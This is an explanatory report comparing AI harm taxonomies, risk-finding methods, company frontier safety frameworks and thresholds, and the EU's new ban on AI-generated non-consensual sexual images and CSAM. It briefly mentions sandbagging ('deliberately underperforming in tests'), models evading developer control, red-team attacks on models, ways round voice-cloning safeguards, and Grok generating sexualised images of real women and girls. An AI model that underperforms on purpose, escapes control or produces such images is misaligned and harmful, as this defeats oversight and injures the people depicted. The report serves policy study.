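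Companies that prohibit the same category of harm can also differ on what it includes. Every set of company policies prohibited harassment. The researchers found 11 specific kinds of harassment across the documents, including threats, humiliation and doxxing (publishing someone's private details), but no company named more than six.

Companies as a group prohibited more kinds of harm than governments did, but no company policy covered the American order's warning against using AI to undermine workers' rights or watch employees excessively. These counts describe policies as of mid-2024, and companies often change their policies. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a larger, ongoing effort in which MIT researchers have mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of risks.

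### One word, several harms

Nearly every list includes "privacy," but its meaning changes from one to the next. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) provides a fourth list, which makes the differences easier to see. It proposes nine categories for reports that would tell customers about an AI product's risks. Sherman and Eisenberg both worked at Credo AI, which published such reports.

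| List | What the privacy category covers | Related matters that fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| AIR 2024 | Unauthorised handling of personal data, divided by type, such as health or location | Doxxing, which counts as harassment |
| MIT repository | Leaks of sensitive information, grouped with attacks on the AI system itself | Surveillance, which counts as malicious use |
| Sherman and Eisenberg | The data a system collects, how it processes them and the conclusions it draws | Data leaks, which count as security, and deliberate surveillance, which counts as misuse |
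| AILuminate | A chatbot's answers to hazardous prompts about privacy | What a company does with its users' data |

An assistant might infer from a woman's public social media posts that she is pregnant, and tell only the user who asked. Sherman and Eisenberg's definition of privacy harm clearly covers this, because it includes the conclusions a system draws. It is much less clear whether a definition that requires a leak would cover it, since the posts were already public. Two companies could therefore both promise to prevent privacy harms and treat this request in opposite ways.

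Sherman and Eisenberg accept that their categories overlap. They ask whether a law requiring companies to reduce privacy risks would also cover closely related security risks, and conclude that the overlap doesn't matter because their list is meant to help people communicate. That may be right for a report to customers, but a company that uses the word "privacy" in a prohibition has to define what it covers so that employees know which requests to block.

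### What a list leaves undecided

A taxonomy lists possible harms without establishing which are unacceptable. AIR 2024 contains both child sexual abuse and "subverting state power", a category taken from Chinese rules. Zeng and colleagues included the second because it appeared in their source documents, and they described as censorship Chinese regulators' efforts to make companies prevent such content. A developer that adopted all 314 categories as red lines would ban political dissent along with child sexual abuse material.

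Ranking the repository's 24 risks required a separate survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 272 experts rated them over three rounds. The experts judged that 18 of the risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*). A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*). A fake nude of one schoolgirl would not count as a catastrophe by this measure, so someone still has to decide which measure suits which harm.

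Domino and Weedon's warning about who writes the lists also applies to academics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers covered matters such as data collected without consent and automated decisions that nobody can appeal, while the safety papers covered systems that improve themselves and outsiders who tamper with the signals used to train a system. The two fields shared several concerns, including malicious use. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify the papers and checked part of its work by hand. They found that about 95% of the papers did not engage seriously with the other field. A company that takes its list from one field is therefore likely to miss some of the harms studied in the other.

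### Ways to search for unlisted harms

In a *scenario analysis*, a team imagines several futures and asks what could go wrong in each. The team first picks a few driving forces, which are events or trends that could change its situation. A developer of video software might consider whether rivals will publish the weights of similar models and whether governments will require labels on AI-made video. Each could happen or not, which gives four futures. The team writes a short account of how each future might come about, discusses the risks it would create or worsen, and plans a response. If weights were public and labels optional, for example, the developer's account bans would be nearly useless for stopping fake campaign videos.

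The technique makes people consider more than the future they expect. But Koessler and Schuett warn that there is little evidence that the scenarios come true, and that the method offers no guidance on choosing the driving forces. They also recommend the fishbone method, which works backwards from an unwanted event. A team writes the event at the head of a diagram and keeps asking why it might happen, under headings such as people, equipment and management. This is quick and often reveals organisational causes, such as a gap between two reviewers' shifts. It works poorly when causes reinforce one another, as when competing companies each cut their safety testing because the others have.

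*Threat modelling* comes from computer security. The team lists who might want to abuse the product, what they want and what they already have. It then sets out the steps an attacker would have to complete and marks where the company could interrupt the attack. Public catalogues help. Ziosi and colleagues mention the ATLAS Matrix, in which the American non-profit MITRE collects tactics for attacking AI systems. Because the exercise starts with an attacker, the team can easily overlook harm that nobody intends.

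Scenario analysis and threat modelling can begin before the product exists, but *red teaming* usually needs a working version for people to attack. Koessler and Schuett note that AI companies use the term both for testing an organisation's security and for trying to make a model produce harmful output. In an open-ended exercise of the second kind, organisers ask testers to get something harmful out of the model in any way they like, without giving them a list of forbidden topics. The organisers save the conversations and sort the results into categories afterwards. Anthropic researchers led by Deep Ganguli used this approach for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), collecting 38,961 attacks. The harmful answers ranged from offensive language to subtler unethical advice.

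Red teamers find problems that nobody predicted, and they produce a transcript that colleagues can examine. But they can find only what they know how to look for. A tester who has never followed a local election won't notice that the model gives the wrong polling place. In many countries testers also can't lawfully try to produce CSAM, even to learn whether a model would make it.

A *human rights impact assessment* begins with the people a product may affect, including those who never use it. The assessors describe the product and the people around it, then ask how the product could interfere with each recognised right. They consult the affected people or their representatives, judge how severe each effect would be, and recommend changes that the company should later check. In 2019, for example, Google published a summary of the consultancy BSR's assessment of a Google tool for recognising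 celebrities in images and video.

A child rights impact assessment follows the same steps using the Convention on the Rights of the Child. Assessors have to consult children themselves and distinguish between ages, since a product may affect a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old very differently. Both kinds of assessment can reveal harms that a security team would not think of as attacks. But they take time, and their quality depends on whom the assessors consult and whether the company acts on what those people say.

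Companies can also learn from harms that have already happened elsewhere. Contributors send reports, mostly from the news, to the AI Incident Database, where volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 media reports. A team can look up products like its own, work out how each incident happened, and consider whether the same sequence of events could occur with its product. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that people report incidents voluntarily, so databases over-represent events that attract attention, and that past incidents may not resemble future ones.

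### One product, two methods

Suppose a company plans to let users of its chat app copy any voice from a ten-second recording. One team makes a threat model, and another does a child rights impact assessment.

The threat modellers think of a fraudster who wants money, a campaigner who wants an opponent's supporters to stay at home, and a pupil who wants to humiliate a classmate. All of them need to find a recording of the voice, get it past the company's checks, generate the speech and reach someone who will believe it. The company can do little about the first and last steps, because recordings are easy to find on social media and anyone can make a telephone call, so the team concentrates on the two middle steps. It proposes that the app require the voice's owner to read a random sentence aloud before it copies the voice, and refuse voices that match those of well-known politicians. The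 team then looks for ways round these safeguards. The pupil could get the classmate to read the sentence as a game, and a candidate for the town council won't be on any list of well-known politicians.

The child rights assessors check the feature against each right in the convention. For privacy, they notice that the company itself would store recordings of children who can't judge what they are agreeing to. The threat modellers had no reason to raise this, because it doesn't involve an attack. In interviews, children might describe parents who would copy a child's voice for a family video channel. For freedom of expression, the assessors consider a twelve-year-old who is losing the ability to speak and could use the feature to keep her own voice. A rule that excluded everyone under 18 would protect other children but prevent her from doing this.

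Both teams find the bullying. The threat modellers know more about how it would happen and where to interrupt it, while the assessors know more about its effect on the victim. The assessors miss the call that keeps voters at home because they were looking at children. The threat modellers miss the harms that come from the company's own storage of recordings and from one of its possible safeguards. If the company could run only one exercise, it would have to decide which of these gaps to accept.

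### What developers and researchers overlook

Rao and colleagues compared the risks that developers and researchers describe with harms that had actually occurred. For the developers' view, they collected 461,181 model cards in July 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. Model cards are documents in which developers describe their models. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those sections contained nothing but the default template. Rao and colleagues used a language model to extract the risks from the other sections, then removed duplicates, which left 2,863 risks.

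They compared all the developers' mentions with an earlier version of the MIT repository, which represented researchers' views, and with the AI Incident Database. The table covers five of the seven MIT domains and gives the percentage of each source's entries in each domain.

| Domain | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4 | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 10 | 6 | 13 |
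| Privacy and security | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2 | 18 | 4 |

Most of the developers' mentions were in the other two domains. Discrimination and toxic output accounted for 44% of mentions and 27% of incidents, and system failures for 37% of mentions and 24% of incidents. Developers were therefore worried about real problems, but they wrote mostly about ones they could observe by testing the model on its own, and far less about what people might do with it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15% of recorded incidents, including one in which scammers used a deepfake video to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars.

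The percentages compare how often people mention a risk with how often the press reports a harm. A small share of mentions doesn't prove that anyone overlooked a risk, because a list has to mention fraud only once to cover it. Slow harms such as job losses rarely become a single news story, so researchers may be right to give them more space than the database does. Hugging Face also hosts models by individuals and small groups, and its model cards don't include large companies' internal records. The language model's sorting of the risks matched human judgement in about 84% of a sample of 50.

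The wording of the model cards is better evidence. The developer of one text-to-video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". This describes a hazard but not who might use the faces, against whom, or with what result. A reader could think of blackmail, a fake candidate or a dating scam, each of which would need a different safeguard. Rao and colleagues recommend that every entry state at least the situation in which the harm could occur. They also found that the share of model cards with a section on risks fell from 17% in 2022 to 14% in 2024.

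### Problems that remain unsolved

Ziosi and colleagues list five open problems in identifying the risks of the most capable AI systems. They describe only one as mainly a failure to apply what experts already know. Companies' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do, and are less systematic about the tools connected to it, who can access it and how they use it.

Traditional techniques for finding harms suit machines with a limited number of parts and predictable faults, whereas a general-purpose model can fail through interactions that nobody has mapped. Teams also lack a systematic way to identify events with no precedent, and incident databases are little help with these. Many AI safeguards are new, so a team may have only a rough idea of how well one works when entering it in a risk register. An aircraft engineer, by contrast, can look up how often a valve has failed over many years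 of use.

The last problem is that developers assess a model early, while many harms appear only after other companies have built it into their products. For example, a company that licenses the voice-copying model might put it into a talking toy used by four-year-olds, whom the original team would have had no reason to interview.

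## How do company safety frameworks decide which harms are unacceptable?

When companies write frontier safety frameworks, they mostly use the scale of a possible harm to decide whether it would justify delaying or stopping a model. They describe a disaster that would be intolerable, work out which abilities would let a model contribute to it, and promise stronger safeguards when a model has those abilities. This method suits engineered pandemics and attacks on power grids, but it leaves out most of the harms that Americans of both parties condemn.

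### How large a harm has to be

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is voluntary and covers the abilities that could lead the company to hold back a model. OpenAI began rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but was still applying its thresholds in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is also voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, from July, as current on 2 December.

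California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, and they can show that they comply by signing a code of practice.

| Document | Term | What falls under it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
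| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Systemic risk | Foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Catastrophic risk | The most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds |
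| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Large-scale effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |

Suppose criminals use a model to shut down hospital computers, and 300 patients die. That is well over the threshold of 50 in SB 53 and in OpenAI's legal document, but below the Preparedness Framework's threshold of thousands of deaths. Anthropic would probably not call the attack catastrophic, because it would not destabilise global systems.

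OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold for the harms covered by its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It says the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. Meeting the threshold also has more serious consequences than a duty to report, since the framework can require the company to halt development.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, rather than a statutory one, and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. A plain meaning can include disasters that a death toll wouldn't measure, such as a small group using AI to seize control of a country. But an employee couldn't tell from it whether an event with 5,000 deaths would qualify. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is more concrete, covering those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

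The EU definition has no numerical threshold, but it includes fundamental rights, so mass surveillance or a rigged election could in principle qualify even if no one died. The evaluation group METR (2025) hosts a framework text, linked to the EU code, that describes systemic risks as those that could "reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm" to such interests. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's legal document has the same four categories and so includes election interference, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. CSAM does not fit any of the four categories.

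New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, covered harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or cost at least $1 billion. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the act requires large developers to publish frameworks on severe harms, such as automated crime and AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents.

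Legislators and companies have partly borrowed these definitions from one another. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI has since adopted SB 53's figures in its own legal document. The similarity between company and legal texts is therefore weak evidence that anyone has independently found the right threshold.

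Other developers also describe a severe outcome and then identify the abilities that could cause it. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lists "Critical Capability Levels" at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, but it doesn't specify a number of deaths. Meta's February 2025 framework focused on catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons.

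xAI's framework of August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control, and included an unusually exact rule. The company would release a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions. Anyone with the questions can check that figure, but it measures how a model behaves in a test. How many people a wrong answer could kill depends on which questions the company put in.

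### One attack or 500 conversations

SB 53 and OpenAI's legal document both use the words "single incident", which can exclude harm spread across many separate events. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice about mixing medicines, and 500 people die after 500 separate conversations over a year. Each conversation leads to one death, so no incident comes near the threshold of more than 50 deaths. If one man uses a model to make nerve gas, releases it in a railway station and kills 51 people, the definition covers the attack, although the chatbot contributed to almost ten times as many deaths.

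SB 53 also covers harm only if the incident involves a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Deaths from bad medical advice would therefore fall outside the law, even if all 500 people died at once. OpenAI's definition is looser. It covers severe harm "including" the 50-death case, so the company may treat scattered deaths as a systemic risk but doesn't have to.

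People could also argue over what counts as one incident. If all 500 deaths followed from one faulty update, the families' lawyers might call the update the incident, while the company's lawyers would call each of the 500 conversations a separate incident. Similarly, a model that helps fraudsters take $200 from each of 10 million people causes $2 billion in losses, twice the legal figure, but in 10 million separate frauds.

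The test is still defensible. A sudden disaster gives the company no chance to correct its product, whereas it could withdraw the update after the first few deaths from bad advice. Families can also sue over a defective product under existing law. But this reasoning assumes that someone notices the pattern. The conversations are private and each family sees only one death, so the company may be the only party able to notice it.

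OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require deaths to come from a single incident, so three thousand deaths spread over a year would be numerous enough to count as severe harm. The framework might still not cover them, because OpenAI also considers how quickly a harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks an ability most closely, testing for it at every major release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

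- *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal route by which frontier AI would lead to a severe harm.
- *Measurable*: OpenAI has tests, or can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: the harm could reach the scale in OpenAI's definition, thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars.
- *Net new*: nobody could have brought about the outcome at that scale, for that cost or with those perpetrators using the tools available in about 2021.
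- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source for its own five criteria. Meta's 2025 version had close equivalents of all of them except measurability. OpenAI currently tracks three abilities: biological and chemical skills, cybersecurity skills, and speeding up AI research. It keeps a second list for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria, such as helping with nuclear weapons and deliberately underperforming in tests.

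OpenAI has not put CSAM, mass surveillance or election manipulation on either list. Applying the criteria to each of them shows why.

An image generator that turns school photographs into CSAM would easily meet several of OpenAI's criteria. The model's link to the harm is obvious. The outcome is arguably net new in its cost and in who can cause it, since in 2021 a teenager could not have made a realistic fake in seconds for free. Nobody can withdraw the pictures once they circulate. The law limits testing, but a team can still check whether the model refuses written requests for such pictures. The harm may not count as severe, however, because OpenAI's definition requires death or "grave injury" and does not mention psychological injury. If grave injury includes lasting trauma, CSAM might qualify, since a popular generator could harm thousands of children. If it means only physical injury,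 as readers will probably assume, CSAM would not qualify however many children were harmed.

Mass surveillance fails the severity criterion for another reason: it mainly harms people's freedom. A government could read every citizen's messages for a decade without killing anyone or shrinking the economy. The harm is also hard to measure in advance. A test can show how accurately a model summarises private messages or identifies critics of the government, but the amount of surveillance that follows depends on who holds the data and what the courts allow. Surveillance comes closer to meeting the novelty criterion. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, and a government using a model could read far more messages with a much smaller staff.

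Election manipulation arguably fits the "irremediable" criterion best, because courts rarely order a new vote once a winner has taken office. But a stolen election causes deaths or economic collapse only through a long chain of later events, and researchers struggle to separate one model's influence on voters from everything else in a campaign. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework when it adopted the criteria, and now relies on other rules and on investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

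OpenAI does not always require such a direct route to harm before it tracks a risk. Faster AI research injures nobody by itself, but OpenAI tracks it because rapid progress could bring new dangers sooner than the company's oversight can deal with them. It describes this risk as plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Someone could make a similar argument about an election that brings a reckless government to power. OpenAI may treat the two differently because it can measure its own pace of research but not how an election would have gone without its model.

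### What a numerical limit would look like

The size of a harm is only half of a limit on risk. Almost any technology has some tiny chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so a full *risk threshold* also states how likely the harm may be. One simple rule, given here purely as an illustration, is that the yearly probability of N or more deaths must stay below 0.1 divided by N:

P(N or more deaths in a year) < 0.1 / N

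If the limit on a disaster's yearly probability is 0.1/N, where N is the number of deaths, the limit for 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10,000. For 10,000 deaths it is 1 in 100,000, so a disaster ten times as large has to be ten times less likely. Someone who thinks that one disaster with 10,000 deaths is worse than ten with 1,000 each could divide by N² instead, which would make the limit fall faster as the number of deaths grows.

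The 0.1 in the formula is a moral and political choice. Someone who expects AI to cure common diseases might accept a larger number, while someone who expects little from it might demand a much smaller one. Somebody also has to decide whether the rule limits each company's risk or the combined risk from all of them. If ten companies each run a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster, the public faces a chance of about 1 in 1,000, even though every company has followed the rule. Anthropic argues that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, and it now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

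Some industries already use numbers like these. Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. American nuclear regulators require operators to show that the chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year, and that the chance of a large radioactive release is below 1 in a million. A country with 100 reactors would average about one damaged core a century at the first limit. French regulators allow a tenth of the American risk of core damage.

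Regulation can be strict without numerical limits. British nuclear regulators, who rely less on fixed figures, require each operator to reduce risk as far as is feasible, and to justify stopping by showing that any further reduction would cost far too much for what it achieved. In the industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, public authorities commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and the operator has to prove that it complies, whereas AI developers have mostly decided for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

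### Why companies test abilities instead

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk thresholds. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background, and the assistance is measured against the tools of 2021. OpenAI won't release a model at this level without strong safeguards. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or if it can carry out the whole process using laboratory equipment without human help. OpenAI promises to halt development at this level, as it does for cyberattacks.

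Before release, a team can test whether a model helps people plan how to start an epidemic, without estimating how many people want to start one. For example, it could give two groups of science graduates the same planning exercise, let only one group use the model, and have specialists mark the answers.

A company that uses a risk threshold can hardly avoid estimating how likely the harm is. Suppose two groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing at least 1,000 people. The yearly risk is about 1 in 50,000, which is below an illustrative limit of 1 in 10,000. If one expert estimates that a new model raises each group's chance to 1 in 10,000, the yearly risk becomes about 1 in 5,000 and the company has to act. If an equally qualified expert puts the new chance at 1 in 50,000, the yearly risk is about 1 in 25,000 and the model passes. The company's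 decision would then depend on a disagreement that no existing data can settle.

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why such estimates are so uncertain. Nuclear engineers can list a reactor's components, estimate how often each one fails and calculate which combinations would damage the core, as an American study first did on a large scale in 1975. A general-purpose model, however, can fail in ways that nobody has listed. Records of past attacks seldom show what AI contributed. As more people use AI for ordinary work, researchers will also find it harder to know what attackers could have done without it.

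The separate estimates also depend on one another. An attacker who is good at one step is often good at the next, so multiplying the steps as if they were independent gives the wrong answer. Five uncertain quantities form ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities form 45. Jackson and colleagues found that most current risk calculations assume the quantities are unrelated.

Capability thresholds are convenient, but testing a model's abilities identifies hazards without measuring risk. The score does not reflect who can use the model or whether the company's safeguards are strong enough. Jackson and colleagues describe two ways to connect test results to actual harm. In one, researchers break an attack into steps, estimate each step with and without AI, and simulate many years to get a range of expected damage. In the other, they draw a network of causes, including the defences, and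 update its probabilities as evidence arrives. Neither method is ready to replace capability thresholds. The EU code calls for "state of the art" methods for this work, but experts disagree on what those are.

Capability thresholds can also be vaguely worded. If graduates who use a model score 20% higher than graduates who don't, two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the model's help was "meaningful".

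Companies can clarify a threshold, as Anthropic did for AI that speeds up AI research. An early 2026 version of its policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) reported that readers had pointed out this could mean twice as much progress in AI's abilities or twice as much output from each researcher. The company clarified that it meant progress in abilities, and the policy now includes a worked example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, together they give a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means getting two such years in one, which is a gain of 81 times (9 × 9) rather than 18 times, a far lower threshold.

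Anthropic also admits that it cannot say in much detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its recommendations therefore rest on developers making a strong argument that their models are safe. The company recognises that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and concludes that outside bodies should ideally judge these arguments.

Evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold becomes harder to interpret as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated research, but said that ruling this out was becoming more difficult and more subjective. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. This approach is cautious, but it also shows that people still have to use judgement when a framework appears to provide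 a test.

### How outsiders graded the frameworks

The most detailed public assessment of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It grades 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, the quotations behind the score, the reasoning and a suggested improvement.

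Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found among its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

| Part of risk management | Median score | Score with every peer's best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

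Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, because they concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.

Companies fall furthest short of what their peers have shown to be possible when it comes to governance. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. These low scores are harder to excuse than those for analysing risk, because appointing an auditor doesn't require solving a scientific problem.

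Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, so Anthropic's score of 34% does not measure how much harm it prevents. They looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, and acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. One of them had also led the earlier paper that proposed the benchmark. Readers who think nuclear power is a poor model for AI will put less weight on the totals. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score describes an older document.

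The findings on vague wording are more robust because readers can check them against the quotations. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", so an outsider can't show that a company has broken such a promise.

### Should the frameworks cover more?

A major argument for a narrow framework is that reviewers have limited time. At OpenAI, a small Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a powerful model needs, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the group also had to rule on celebrity deepfakes and insulting jokes, it would have less time for engineered viruses. Halting development is also an extreme measure that makes most sense when a company cannot correct its mistake after release.

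Some harms are also easier to address outside a framework. OpenAI argues that monitoring a product in use is a better defence against influence campaigns than testing a model beforehand, because much depends on how people use it. Anthropic addresses harms that are not catastrophic through its Usage Policy and other work. For CSAM, a capability threshold could offer less protection than a usage policy, because it would require safeguards only once a model became good enough at making the material, while a usage policy can forbid the material outright, whatever its quality.

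In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies only to specific, named threats that meet all five criteria, so it leaves out any danger that nobody has modelled, however large. Measurability is the most questionable criterion, because lacking a good test for a harm does not make the harm more tolerable. OpenAI's second list partly answers this objection by including some poorly understood abilities while the company develops tests for them.

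A framework's narrow scope also affects how closely a company reviews a harm before launch. If a model has a dangerous biological skill, the company can delay its launch until senior staff are satisfied with the safeguards. A harm that appears only in the usage policy may get no comparable review, and the company may first learn of it from complaints. Before Grok's launch, testers could have uploaded pictures of adult volunteers to check whether it would undress them. Predicting this harm required neither rare expertise nor a complicated estimate of probability.

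The law also treats safety frameworks and usage policies differently. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. This rule does not cover promises that appear only in a usage policy. Companies therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to keep their frameworks short.

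The arguments about attention and testing are good reasons to keep weapons and fake nudes in separate documents, but much weaker reasons to give the smaller harms a less strict procedure. A company could keep the Preparedness Framework's thresholds unchanged and still require a test for non-consensual sexual images before every release, publish the result and name the person who decides how to respond to it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) outlines OpenAI's plans for revising the framework, which include stronger monitoring, security and alignment during training and deployment but not a wider list of harms.

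## What does a legal ban on a specific AI harm have to define?

Since 2 December 2026 the European Union has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that make CSAM. To fine a company, a regulator must show that its product falls under the ban, so EU lawmakers had to decide which images count, what consent means and how much a developer has to do to prevent misuse. Their definitions leave out some images that most people would condemn.

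### Article 5 before the ban

Lawmakers put the new prohibitions in Article 5 of the AI Act. Lawyers often call the contents of that article red lines, as in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The original eight have applied since February 2025, and forbid:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to similar effect
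- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them unfairly as a result
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of them
- building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of images
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer such things as political views or sexual orientation
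- identifying people by their faces or other biometric data in public, in real time, for law enforcement

Several of these prohibitions have exceptions. For instance, an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons, and police may use live identification in a few serious cases. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain the eight prohibitions with examples. The guidelines are "well over 100 pages long", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, although the prohibitions take up only a few pages of the law. The Commission wrote them to help authorities enforce Article 5 consistently and companies comply with it, but they are not binding (DLA Piper, 2025).

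### How the Grok affair led to a new prohibition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to make the AI Act easier to comply with. It did not include a ban on undressing tools. In late December, xAI gave its chatbot Grok a new image-editing feature, and within days people were using it to make realistic sexualised pictures of women and girls, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Euronews' *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?* (2026) put the number of non-consensual images in the millions. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* reports that X blamed its users for what they had typed.

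A Commission spokesperson called the pictures "appalling" and "clearly illegal". On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Britain's communications regulator, Ireland's data protection authority and California's attorney general also opened investigations.

Although the pictures were already illegal, more than 50 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had asked the Commission whether existing law also prohibited the apps themselves, as Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers push limits on AI nudity apps* reported. Authorities already had some powers under laws on platforms and personal data. Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor quoted in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes*, said that they could order X to change the feature or switch it off. In October 2025 Italy's data protection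 authority had barred the undressing site Clothoff from processing Italians' personal data, according to MLex's *Clothoff fake nudity AI tool banned from using Italian users' personal data* (2025). But none of these laws stated outright that nobody may sell such a tool. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who negotiated the omnibus, told Euronews (2026) that people saw this as a "lacuna" and the omnibus as a chance to fill it.

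America's Take It Down Act covers publishing the images, not the tools that make them, which the EU ban targets. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on new British criminal offences that also target the tools.

In March, two parliamentary committees added the ban to Parliament's version of the omnibus at the Greens' initiative. Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May, and McNamara told the news agency AFP that the EU had "drawn a red line" (Khaleej Times, *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*, 2026). Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

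The vote was on the whole omnibus, so the 231 members who did not vote in favour did not necessarily oppose the ban. The omnibus also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028 and relaxed the rules for machinery, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. An MEP who wanted the ban but disliked the delays had a good reason to abstain.

### What the words cover

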